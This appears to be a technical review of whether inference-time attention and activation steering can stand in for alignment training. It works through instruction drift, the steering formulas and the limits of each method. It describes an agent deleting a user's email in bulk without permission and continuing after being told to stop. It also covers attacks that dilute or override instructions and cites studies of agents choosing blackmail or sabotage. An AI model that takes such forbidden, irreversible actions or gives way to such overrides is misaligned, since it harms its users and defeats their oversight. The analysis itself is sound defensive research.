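# How far raising the weight of instructions at inference can replace trained alignment

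## What is being compared, and what would count as a substitute

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, based on the text so far. Its developers can control what it writes through training or instructions. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and the change persists in every later conversation. An instruction is text added to the input, and it works only to the extent that it influences what the model generates next. That influence is the instruction's *salience*. Researchers have found several ways to increase it at inference, meaning while the model runs, without changing the weights. How much of alignment training could these methods replace?

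Suppose a company instructs its assistant, "Always reply in French." The assistant does so at first, but fifty turns later, after a long exchange in English, a user asks what a tourist does in London and it answers in English. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) included this instruction in a set of a hundred in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, and found that compliance slipped within eight rounds of conversation in the models of that time. This decline in compliance is usually called *instruction drift*.

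The stakes are higher with "ask before deleting anything." In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until told. The routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue's real inbox was much larger. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explains that its size triggered compaction, in which the software condenses older material to make room, and that her instruction was lost in the process. The agent then began deleting email in bulk and continued while she typed three messages telling it to stop. It is unclear whether those messages reached the model in time.

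These are different failures. In the French case, the instruction is still in the input but has too little effect on the output. In the inbox case, the instruction is no longer in the input, so a method that multiplies its weight can't work.

### How a transformer weighs its input

A model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context* is all the tokens it can use at a given moment, including the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of any tools it has used. The *system prompt* is the part of the context that the developer or operator places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. Context has a maximum length. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, when a ChatGPT conversation exceeds that length, the software shortens the history, favouring the newest and most relevant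 material.

Nearly all current language models are based on the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. As Raschka explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, the query is used to search for relevant tokens, the key is what queries are matched against, and the value is the information passed on if the match is good.

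To update the token at position *t*, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including *t*, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length *d*. The *softmax* function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

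Suppose a context has three tokens, "French", "London" and "?", with vectors of four numbers each. The query of "?" has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the three keys. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If each value were a single number for how strongly it pushes towards a French answer, with +1 for "French", −1 for "London" and 0 for the question mark, the output would be about 0.42, a push towards French.

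If ten more English words are added before the question mark, each scoring the same as "London", the total rises to 38.3 and the weight on "French" falls to 0.19. The eleven English words have a combined weight of 0.78, and the output is −0.59. The added words dilute the instruction without contradicting it.

A *span* is a stretch of text, and its *attention mass* is the share of a head's weight that falls on it. Attention mass is an imperfect measure of influence because the value matters too. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) breaks a model's output into contributions from each position and head, each of which depends on both the attention weight and the direction in which the value pushes. A real model has many heads in many layers, and their outputs add up in the activation vectors. After the last layer, another softmax converts the final vector into a probability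 for every possible next token.

Some layers no longer work this way. According to Raschka, five out of six layers in Google's Gemma 3 can attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, so an earlier instruction has no weight in those layers to increase. Other models replace most of their attention layers with modules that keep a compressed running summary and never form token-to-token weights. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* catalogues 101 open-weight models, of which 27 mix short-range with full-range attention and 22 use recurrent or linear-attention layers. Only one has no self-attention. Methods that act on attention can therefore still be used on almost all of these models, though in some they can act on only a minority of the layers.

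### What alignment training puts into the weights

In pretraining, a model learns to continue documents by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Given "Always reply in French", a pretrained model may well add a second rule and a third, as if completing a style guide. Later training on conversations teaches it to act on such instructions. This ability to follow instructions is the most basic part of *trained alignment*. Raising an instruction's weight presupposes this ability, because a model that treats the instruction as text to continue won't necessarily obey it when it is given more weight.

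Training also installs an order of priority, the *instruction hierarchy*. OpenAI's version, as Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state it, runs from system messages through developer and user messages down to the output of tools. They define it with sets. Start with all possible responses and go down the ranks. If the set still allowed is $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$ and the next source's instructions permit the set $\mathcal{C}_i$, then

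$$\mathcal{B}_i=\begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if the two sets overlap}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the highest-priority rule is to answer only in French and a user asks for brevity, the acceptable answers are short and in French. If the user asks for English instead, no answer can satisfy both instructions, so the user's request is disregarded.

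Which instruction takes priority depends on more than how strongly each is emphasized or which came first. Under OpenAI's rules, a later message overrides an earlier one of the same rank. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, lets operators bar users from changing the reply language, which implies that users can otherwise change it. Whether the assistant *should* still be speaking French at turn fifty depends on who asked for English and what the operator allowed, and an attention weight does not encode either.

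The remaining part is *trained defaults*, which govern situations that no instruction mentions. Some, such as tone, are easy to override, while others are firm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates overridable defaults from hard rules that neither developers nor users can lift. Once compaction had removed Yue's instruction, only a default could have protected her email. The Model Spec does call for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file.

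How far defaults reach beyond the training data has to be tested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could use blackmail or sabotage to reach a goal. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* has the dilemma and the model gives advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios built like the test. It also did better on a separate, broader audit. But safety training doesn't cover everything, and they hypothesize that where it is thin, the model falls back on habits from pretraining, including what science fiction suggests an AI would do.

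The same work shows that training can easily turn an instruction into a disposition. To make some of the training data, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt, collected the better answers that resulted, and deleted the instructions before training on the answers, which made the instructed behavior the model's default.

### Where the run-time methods act

The simplest methods change the text. A developer can repeat the instruction, move it closer to the end, or reword it for emphasis, without access to the model's internals. *Attention steering* changes the attention weights so that a chosen span has more influence on the output. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a constant to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens before the softmax. *Activation steering*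 edits the activation vectors, for instance by adding a direction associated with refusal or cheerfulness, and may not refer to any written instruction. A last group of methods changes the output probabilities. Classifier-free guidance, which Li and colleagues used as a baseline, runs the model with and without the system prompt and amplifies the difference between the two predictions.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. DIRECTER, the method in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), steers the model through its stored keys and values for earlier tokens, and adjusts the steering strength at each step according to how plausible the resulting output is.

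### Three claims about replacement

It is easy to slide between three different claims here, and they call for different experiments.

The boldest claim is that salience can replace training altogether, so that putting enough weight on the right instructions turns a model fresh from pretraining into an aligned assistant. This resembles the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and that later training mostly makes it accessible. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the idea measurable by asking how short a program can bring a given model to a given score, counting any prompt, data or extra weights the program contains. Some programs were very short, including one of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) that raised a pretrained model with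 32 billion parameters to 72.2% on school mathematics problems.

Prompts alone, however, brought modest gains. For a smaller pretrained model, Olmo3-7B, the best score on a test of instruction following required about 25 million bits (three megabytes). After post-training, anything beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that part of this contrast may arise because the post-training data included material for the same test. Still, the contrast seems to count against the idea that a pretrained model lacks only a well-weighted prompt.

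*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), by contrast, reports that pretrained Qwen3 models steered at 20% to 40% of the tokens they generated matched or beat their instruction-trained counterparts on most benchmarks. Steering at that many tokens can provide much more guidance than a fixed prompt, which may explain why the results differ. It is also a broader intervention than adding weight to a written instruction.

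A narrower claim is that added weight replaces training for one stated constraint, such as answering in French or asking before deleting. The model would have general alignment training but no fine-tuning on that constraint, and the added weight would make it follow the constraint as well as fine-tuning would have. Testing this requires a comparison with a model fine-tuned on that constraint.

The most modest claim is that boosting an instruction adds something to a trained model, and testing it only requires comparing the same model with and without the boost. Guardieiro and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. If boosting outperforms an ordinary prompt on that model, that is good evidence that boosting adds something. It can't show that the earlier training was dispensable, because the boosted instruction still relied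 on that training.

### Three tests, and the trouble with averages

The long-context test measures whether a model keeps following an instruction as the conversation or task grows, for example whether its fiftieth answer is still in French. Nobody opposes the instruction in this test.

The competing-instruction test adds an instruction that is incompatible with the target instruction. It needs separate treatment because success without conflict predicts little about success under conflict. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) found that rule-following was strong when the target instruction appeared alone and much weaker when a contrary one was present. A model passes if it follows the instruction with more authority, which is sometimes the newer and less prominent one.

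In the deliberate-dilution test, an attacker who wants the instruction to fail controls part of the context. The attacker can pad it with thousands of harmless tokens, bury a dangerous request in the middle so that its warning signs are diluted too, and choose wording that draws attention. If one attempt fails, the attacker can revise it and try again, which makes this an *adaptive attack*.

A substitute would have to do well on these tests without making the model worse in ordinary use. According to *The Safety Operator* (2026), boosting can strengthen a safety instruction but cannot relax one that a harmless request triggers, so it cannot fix *over-refusal*. Training can do both. Guo and colleagues included tasks in which refusing a harmless request counted as failure, and training raised the score on held-out tasks of that kind from 0.79 to 1.00. But training also lowered the same model's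 win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model from 0.71 to 0.66.

Their results also show why an average can mislead. They trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that revised each message based on whether it had led to a broken rule. On average across 16 benchmarks, the trained model obeyed the hierarchy 94.1% of the time, up from 84.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the figure was 88.2%, up from 63.8%. Training helped more under attack than on average, but the remaining failure rate was twice as high, at 11.8% against 5.9%.

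Even a 5.9% chance of success matters more with an attacker than with an ordinary user, because an attacker will keep trying. If each attempt is independent and has that chance, an attacker succeeds at least once 46% of the time with ten attempts and 95% of the time with fifty. Real attempts are not independent. Some rules may hold against everything a particular attacker knows how to try, while an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than fifty attempts.

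## What theory says about adding weight to an instruction

How much a new token dilutes an instruction depends on how each attention head scores the token. The calculation is easiest when all tokens score the same. Real heads are more selective, but equal scores give a baseline for comparing the steering methods.

A 50-token instruction has 10% of the attention mass (50/500) in a context of 500 tokens, and about 0.16% in a context of 32,000 tokens.

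The instruction's odds are its mass divided by the mass of everything else. They are 50 to 450 in the short context and 50 to 31,950 in the long one, so a method has to multiply the odds by 71 to restore the 10%.

It can do this in two equivalent ways. One is to multiply the instruction's weights by 71 after the softmax and then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The other is to add a constant *B*, called a bias, to the instruction's scores before the softmax. Since exp(*s* + *B*) = *e*<sup>*B*</sup> exp(*s*), the bias multiplies each of the instruction's terms by *e*<sup>*B*</sup>, and the softmax does the rescaling. If the instruction's mass was π, it becomes

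$$\pi'=\frac{e^{B}\pi}{e^{B}\pi+1-\pi}$$

Multiplying the odds by 71 takes a bias of ln 71, or about 4.3.

That bias is right for only one context length. In the 500-token context, it would raise the instruction's share from 10% to 89%, leaving 11% for everything else, including the user's question. Holding the instruction at 10% in a context of *N* tokens requires a bias of ln((*N* − 50)/450). This grows slowly, by about 0.7 for each doubling of a long context, and reaches 7.7 at a million tokens.

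Training could teach the model to score instructions higher than other text. But if that advantage is fixed, the odds still halve whenever the rest of the context doubles, however large the advantage is.

### Four rules for adding the weight

The published methods differ in how they choose the multiplier and in which heads they apply it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which scales down everything outside the chosen span *S* by a factor *c*. If α<sub>*j*</sub> is the original weight on token *j*, the new weight is

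$$\alpha'_j=\begin{cases}\alpha_j/Z & j\in S\\ c\,\alpha_j/Z & j\notin S\end{cases}\qquad Z=\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_j+c\sum_{j\notin S}\alpha_j$$

They set *c* to 0.01. After rescaling, this is the same as multiplying the instruction's weights by 100, or adding a bias of 4.6 before the softmax. They considered and rejected adding a constant to the weights after the softmax. If two instruction tokens have weights of 0.02 and 0.01, adding 1 to each makes them nearly equal, which erases the 2:1 ratio between them. A constant added before the softmax multiplies both weights by the same factor, so it preserves the ratio.

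PASTA steers only certain attention heads. To find them, Zhang and colleagues steered one head at a time on small training sets from several tasks and kept the heads that ranked near the top on every task. On LLaMA-7B, the method worked best with 50 to 100 heads.

Split-softmax, from Li and colleagues, raises the instruction's mass to a power γ between 0 and 1, so that

$$\pi'=\pi^{\gamma}$$

and then scales the weights inside and outside the span to fit. Small masses get larger multipliers than big ones do. Going from 0.16% to 10% takes a power of about 0.36. In the 500-token context the same power gives 44%, about half of what the fixed bias gives.

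Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, set a target instead. Their method, SpotLight, checks the instruction's mass in each head for each token that the model processes. If the mass π is below the target ψ, it adds

$$B=\ln\frac{\psi}{\pi}$$

to the instruction's scores. With their usual target of 10%, the instruction gets no boost in the short context and a multiplier of 64 in the long one. The result there is 9.1%, slightly under the target, because the multiplier acts on the odds and the target is a share. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that whenever the mass starts at or below the target, it ends up between ψ/(1 + ψ) and ψ. For a target of 10%, that means between 9.1% and 10%.

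InstABoost, from Guardieiro and colleagues, is the simplest of the four. It adds the same *B* to the instruction's scores in every head of every layer. They tuned the multiplier *e*<sup>*B*</sup> between 1 and 20. If all tokens started with equal scores, a multiplier of 20 would keep the 50-token instruction at 10% or more of the attention up to a context of about 9,000 tokens.

| Rule and setting | Mass in 500 tokens | Mass in 32,000 tokens | Multiplier on the odds (500 / 32,000) |
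|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10% | 0.16% | 1 / 1 |
| PASTA, *c* = 0.01 (steered heads only) | 92% | 13.5% | 100 / 100 |
| Split-softmax, γ = 0.36 | 44% | 10% | 7 / 71 |
| SpotLight, target 10% | 10% | 9.1% | 1 / 64 |
| InstABoost, *B* = 4.3 | 89% | 10% | 71 / 71 |
| InstABoost, multiplier 20 | 69% | 3.0% | 20 / 20 |

SpotLight handles changes in length best, but it treats all heads alike, including those whose function is unrelated to the instruction. If such a head gives the instruction 0.01% of its attention, SpotLight raises that to 9.1%, while a multiplier of 20 raises it only to 0.2%. Guardieiro and colleagues argue that a small constant bias makes selecting heads unnecessary, since it barely changes heads that give the instruction little attention. Zhang and colleagues found that steering all heads worked worse than steering selected ones. The two findings may be compatible, because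 PASTA's multiplier of 100 is five times the largest that Guardieiro and colleagues tried.

### Instructions as rules that compete

Guardieiro and colleagues try to connect this arithmetic to whether the model follows the instruction, which the arithmetic alone does not show. They use Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that two of them helped to develop. It treats a transformer layer as applying if-then rules. The model's state is a list of facts, each on (1) or off (0), and a rule is *applicable* when every fact in its "if" part is on. Suppose "the user has asked a question" is on, and the instruction supplies the rule "if the user has asked a question, the reply is in French." Applying the rule turns on "the reply is in French."

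Attention picks out the applicable rules. Each of them scores 0, and every other rule scores at most −λ, where λ is a large gap, so nearly all the weight falls on applicable rules. Let *m* be the number that come from the instruction and *k* the number that come from everything else. With a bias *B* (smaller than λ) on the instruction's rules, the state changes from *s*<sub>*t*</sub> to

$$\tilde{s}_{t+1}=s_t+\frac{\mu e^{B}}{me^{B}+k}\sum_{\text{instruction}}\beta_i+\frac{\mu}{me^{B}+k}\sum_{\text{competing}}\beta_j+\varepsilon_t$$

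Here β lists the facts that a rule switches on, μ is a fixed scale, and ε is a small error from attention that leaks to rules that don't apply. The model then rounds values of at least 2/3 to "on" and values of at most 1/3 to "off." The bias makes each instruction rule count *e*<sup>*B*</sup> times as much as each competing rule.

Now suppose the user's message contains a rule that pushes "the user has asked a question" downwards with strength κ. If the fact goes off, the French rule no longer applies. The value has to fall from 1 to 1/3, so, ignoring the small error, μκ/(*me*<sup>*B*</sup> + *k*) must be at least 2/3. Compared with no bias, the strength that this override needs has grown by a factor of

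$$\frac{me^{B}+k}{m+k}$$

The same factor applies to an override that plants a fact that the instruction doesn't support.

With *B* = 3, *e*<sup>*B*</sup> is about 20. If the instruction and the rest of the context supply 50 applicable rules each, an override has to be about 10.5 times as strong as it would without the added weight. If the instruction supplies one rule and the context supplies 99, it has to be only 1.2 times as strong. Because strengths add up, an attacker could meet even the higher requirement by repeating the override about ten times as often instead of writing a stronger one.

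Cancelling the instruction's rule before it takes effect is much harder. For this, Guardieiro and colleagues prove a separate bound. Again ignoring the small error, it is

$$\kappa\ge e^{B}-\frac{me^{B}+k}{3\mu}$$

With μ = 100 and the unfavourable case of one instruction rule against 99, the strength needed for cancellation rises from 0.67 to 19.7 as *B* goes from 0 to 3, a factor of about 30. In the same context, the bias barely helped against erasing or planting a fact. It helps more against cancellation because the instruction itself pushes against cancellation, and the bias strengthens that push. When an override plants something the instruction never mentions, the instruction doesn't push against it, so the bias helps only by taking weight away from the override.

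*k* counts only the competing rules that apply at that step, so ten thousand words of weather data that trigger no rule don't increase it. It does grow as the model works, because Logicbreaks records the state at each step and counts each record as a competing rule. A long answer therefore weakens the protection against erasing and planting even when no user objects to the instruction.

Filler can still have an effect through leaked attention. The bound on this effect grows with the square of the number of rules in the context, whether or not they apply. With 32,000 rules, λ has to exceed about 21 just to offset that square. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual leakage may be much smaller. If all tokens have equal scores, they all compete for attention, whereas in Logicbreaks filler is almost harmless if the gap in scores is large enough. Real heads probably lie between these two cases,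 but we can't determine where from theory alone.

### The same bias weakens useful context

The user's question and any documents also count as competing material. Guardieiro and colleagues prove that a boosted model still applies both the instruction and the useful context correctly if, at every step,

$$\frac{\mu}{me^{B}+k}-\bar\varepsilon\ge\frac{2}{3}$$

where the last term on the left is the largest possible leakage error. With μ = 100 and 50 rules on each side, the fraction is 1.0 without a bias and 0.09 with *B* = 3. A single rule from the user could then no longer turn on a fact. With one instruction rule against 99, the fraction is 0.84 and the user's rule still works.

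The fraction has the same denominator as the override bound, so the gain and the damage increase together. A bias that makes an override need 10.5 times the strength also makes each useful rule 10.5 times weaker, because the weights don't depend on whether a rule is malicious or helpful. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since several user rules that support the same fact could still turn it on together. If the user supplies facts but no rules, such as "I'm in London," the bias does no harm in this model.

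A larger μ would allow a stronger bias. But μ sets how strongly the values act on the state, so it is a property of the model, not the prompt. In a real transformer, its equivalent would come from training.

Guardieiro and colleagues also prove that SpotLight suppresses useful context if its target is too high. Their proof assumes that the instruction's mass reaches the target, but under Venkateswaran and Contractor's formula it can fall short. With 50 rules on each side and μ = 100, the theorem implies that a single user rule stops working once the target passes 67%. At that target, the formula raises the instruction's mass from 50% to only 57%, and the user's rule still works. Other values do produce suppression, but the threshold is higher than the theorem implies.

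To test the theory, Guardieiro and colleagues took a small network that had learned to apply if-then rules to artificial facts. They added override text, repeated it, and varied the bias *B*. With a larger bias, it took more repetitions to make the network forget a fact or skip a rule. The evidence on planting facts was less direct, because repetition didn't reliably plant the intended facts. Instead, it made the output depend less on the original prompt, and the bias slowed this effect. Without override text, the network's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.3% as *B* rose from 0 to 2.5.

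These results support the predicted direction of the effects. They can't show that a language model treats its instructions as rules of this kind, because the network had learned only to apply such rules. Guardieiro and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only simple if-then rules (propositional Horn logic). An instruction like "Don't delete anything unless the user has confirmed" is awkward to put in that form because it depends on a fact being absent.

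### Why attention might fall between turns

Li and colleagues tracked one attention head of LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If all tokens had equal scores, an instruction's share would instead decline smoothly with every new token.

One suggested explanation is geometric. A *convex cone* is a set of vectors that contains every sum of its members with positive coefficients, and it is shaped somewhat like the beam of a torch. An attention head's output is such a sum because attention weights are positive. Suppose that the system prompt's vectors lie in a narrow cone and that each head's value transformation keeps vectors inside it. Then the tokens the model generates stay in approximately the same cone. The user's words can bring in vectors from outside,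 which widens the cone that holds the whole conversation.

Li and colleagues prove that if user tokens point in random directions, 4*D* + 2 ln(1/η) of them are enough for the cone to fill the whole space with probability 1 − η, where *D* is the number of dimensions. For the largest Llama 2 model, *D* is 8,192, so this guarantee needs about 33,000 tokens. Filling the space always takes at least *D* + 1 vectors, and Llama 2 could read only 4,096 tokens, so the cone can't have filled the space in their experiments. They also show that when the cone widens only partly, each dimension that the user's tokens add cuts the original cone's share of the total volume by roughly a constant factor.

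The theorem's assumptions are strong. The argument leaves out the feed-forward and normalisation layers, and it assumes that users write in random directions, which real users don't. A more basic problem is that the cone doesn't determine the attention weights. If a model writes 450 tokens inside the cone of a 50-token instruction and all tokens score equally, the instruction's attention mass still falls to 10%. The theorem may explain why a model's own text stays similar to its prompt. Explaining the level stretches in the measurements would also require a link between the volume of a cone and attention mass, which Li and colleagues offer only as an intuition.

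### A formula for the moment when output turns bad

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) derives a formula from attention for how long good output lasts before it turns bad. The study appeared in the journal *Patterns* on October 8, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

They reduce the model to one effective attention head. The vector **g** stands for good output, such as "the Earth is round," and **u** for undesirable output, such as "the Earth is flat." The vectors **p**<sub>*i*</sub> stand for the conversation so far. The head takes a weighted average of everything in the context, and the next output is good or bad depending on whether **g** or **u** has the larger dot product with that average. Each good output then joins the context as another copy of **g**. If **g** is more aligned with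 **u** than with itself, which is possible when **u** is the longer vector, each good output brings the bad one closer. The number of good outputs before the change is

$$n^*=\frac{\sum_i(\mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{u})\,e^{\mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}/T}}{(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{g})\,e^{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{g}/T}}$$

rounded up, where *T* is a constant that comes from the scaling of attention scores. The numerator is the context's push towards good output. The denominator measures how much each new good output undermines that push.

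The formula has no term for steering, but we can add a bias *B* to an instruction's scores, which multiplies that instruction's terms in the numerator by *e*<sup>*B*</sup>. Johnson and Huo illustrate their theory with **g** = (0.8, 0) and **u** = (0.9, 0.5). Their example context has two items at (0.4, −0.3), which favour good output, and two at (0.2, 0.2), which favour bad output. With *T* = 1 and no bias, the output turns bad after one good output. If the first two items are the instruction and get a bias of 3, it turns bad after 39 good outputs.

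The output still turns bad, because the bias doesn't change the denominator. That may not matter if the answer ends first, and Johnson and Huo suggest adding content to the context to delay the change past the end of the output. To prevent the change at any length, **g** and **u** have to move. Johnson and Huo argue that alignment training can in principle do this, by moving the two so far apart that good output no longer leads to bad output. They add that training can't remove the competition for attention, so a new topic or an adversarial prompt could bring the problem back.

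Under the formula, adding weight to a good instruction delays failure, while training can remove the cause of failure for the topics it covers. The evidence for the formula is limited. On six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, it correctly predicted whether bad output would come immediately or later in 15 of 16 cases, excluding two borderline ones. Always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13 of all 18 cases.

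Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the theory to many layers. In the extended theory, output turns bad once the remaining share of the original prompt falls to a critical value, which again depends on how the good and bad vectors are arranged. They correctly predicted immediate or delayed failure in 19 of 21 cases, on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Both studies used pretrained models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, not trained assistants, so the claim about alignment training rests on the mathematics rather than on experiments.

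### What more attention can't supply

There is a limit to what any of the four steering rules can do in a single head. As *B* grows, the instruction's mass approaches 1, and the head's output approaches

$$\frac{\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_j}$$

where *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is the value of token *j*. This is the average of the instruction's own values, and it is what the head would produce for the same query if it could see only the instruction. Even an unlimited boost can only bring out information that those values already carry. Pretraining and later training set the matrices that produce the values, as well as the layers that turn the result into words. Editing the stored values directly would avoid this limit, but that does more than add weight.

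The theories assume that the model has already learned what to do with an instruction. Logicbreaks, for example, starts with instruction rules that already have the right consequences. If a pretrained model treats "Always reply in French" as a line from a style guide and continues the guide, adding weight to that sentence could make the model write more of the guide rather than reply in French.

A similar problem arises when the instruction is clear but complying takes judgement. "Be helpful" contains little information about what would help a particular person, so the model has to work out the rest. Venkateswaran and Contractor saw no improvement from SpotLight on such requirements, and suggest that meeting them may depend more on the model's inherent capabilities.

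## Measurements of how instructions lose force with position and length

The theories differ on how much filler weakens an instruction. Filler weakens it if all tokens score equally, but does almost no harm in the if-then model of Guardieiro and colleagues. Measurements of unsteered models can show which theory is closer to the truth. Some studies vary where an instruction or fact appears in the context, and others vary the amount or kind of text that follows it.

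### Where the instruction stands

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) tested how well models answer a question when one of several documents in the context contains the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. Most research on position has kept to this kind of task, as *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out. Instructions work differently, because a question about a document leads the model back to it, while a rule like "ask before deleting anything" applies all the time, often without anything later in the conversation referring to it.

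*Found in the Middle* (2024) linked the U-shaped curve to models giving some positions more attention regardless of their content, but did not explain why they do this. Later work looks for the cause in the architecture, starting with *causal masking*, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every token can therefore draw on the first one, and later layers pass its content on again.

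A four-token example shows the effect. Suppose every token attends equally to itself and everything before it. After one layer, 25% of the last token's content comes from each of the four. After two layers the shares are 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, from first to last, because the tokens it attends to already contain content from the first. With attention alone, the shares favour only the beginning. But a transformer layer also has a *residual connection*, which adds a token's existing vector to whatever attention brings in. If the two count equally, the shares after two layers are 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%, which form a lopsided U.

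In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derives the U-shaped curve for many layers and long contexts, and shows that it exists before any training. For a network with *H* layers, the influence of the middle of the context is of order 1/(*H* − 1)!, which is tiny for a deep network. Chowdhury doesn't claim that training can't overcome this.

Position encodings, which tell the model the order of the tokens, add a bias of their own. Some weaken attention over distance and so favour recent text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses how these encodings interact with causal masking. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also accounts for residual connections. When compared with measurements in 30 combinations of model and dataset, its estimates of each token's influence had about 85% less error on average than those of two simpler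 methods.

*Attention sinks* are tokens, often the first in the context, that attract heavy attention regardless of their meaning. Xiang (2026) notes in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* that these tokens absorb attention weight without passing on anything specific to the prompt. They can therefore make the start of a context look more influential than it is.

The U-shaped pattern still appears in some recent tests. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) gave models ten synthetic reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative. At all four model sizes, the negative review influenced the answer more when it came first or last.

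*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that compliance fell as a list grew to ten instructions, but those in the middle generally did no worse than the first or last. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a harmful request broken into fragments and found that moving the fragments around a long context made little difference to how safely the models responded.

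*The Compliance Gap* (2026) put identical instructions in the system prompt, in the user's message or in a tool description, or repeated them. Compliance ranged from 26% for the tool description to 65% with repetition. The content of the instruction explained 36% of the variation, while its placement explained 9%. The placements differ in more than distance, so the low figure for tool descriptions may partly reflect training that gives text from tools less authority.

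Where position matters for instructions, later seems to be better. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) placed a side constraint at different points in a context that the software then condensed. The later the constraint came, the more often it survived, and it survived more often in the middle than at the top, where the U-shaped curve would predict an advantage. *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) found that models followed an instruction better when it came after the text they had to translate or summarise. This evidence suggests that a system prompt, which comes at the top, may not get the advantage that facts often have there.

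### How much text, and what kind

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the effects of context length and content separately. Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu surrounded the sentence with random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. Four of the five models, all of them small, gave the right code about 97% of the time or more. One of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, showed no meaningful loss of accuracy when Liu extended the context to 32,000 tokens. When Liu replaced the neutral filler with similar sentences about secret codes, that model's accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%.

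Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the river. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without such a sentence and 25% to 52% with at least one. Sentences about the codes of other things had little effect. For retrieval, then, real attention heads seem closer to the if-then model than to the model with equal scores.

Liu found that hiding filler text from a model's attention, not the length of the input, lowered accuracy in a retrieval task. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell by 46 percentage points when the filler was hidden and did not fall when the same filler was visible. Liu was repeating an earlier experiment that hid the filler but numbered the remaining tokens as if it were still there. Accuracy had fallen in that experiment too, which seemed to show that length does harm by itself. Liu attributes the drop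 to the long gaps that hidden text leaves in the numbering, which models never encounter in training.

But some filler does harm even when it doesn't compete. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 4,096 tokens of blank space cut the same model's score from 59% to 36%, while ordinary neutral text of that length cut it only to 57.5%.

Xiang's measurements come closer to the situation of an instruction. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the activation vectors after *t* tokens. Because the later text was identical, any remaining difference was a trace of the prompt inside the model. It shrank roughly as

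$$t^{-\alpha}$$

with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers of trained models. At α = 0.6, ten times as much text leaves a quarter of the trace. How different the prompts were affected the size of the trace but hardly its rate of decline: in the last layer that Xiang reports for one model, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed by a word.

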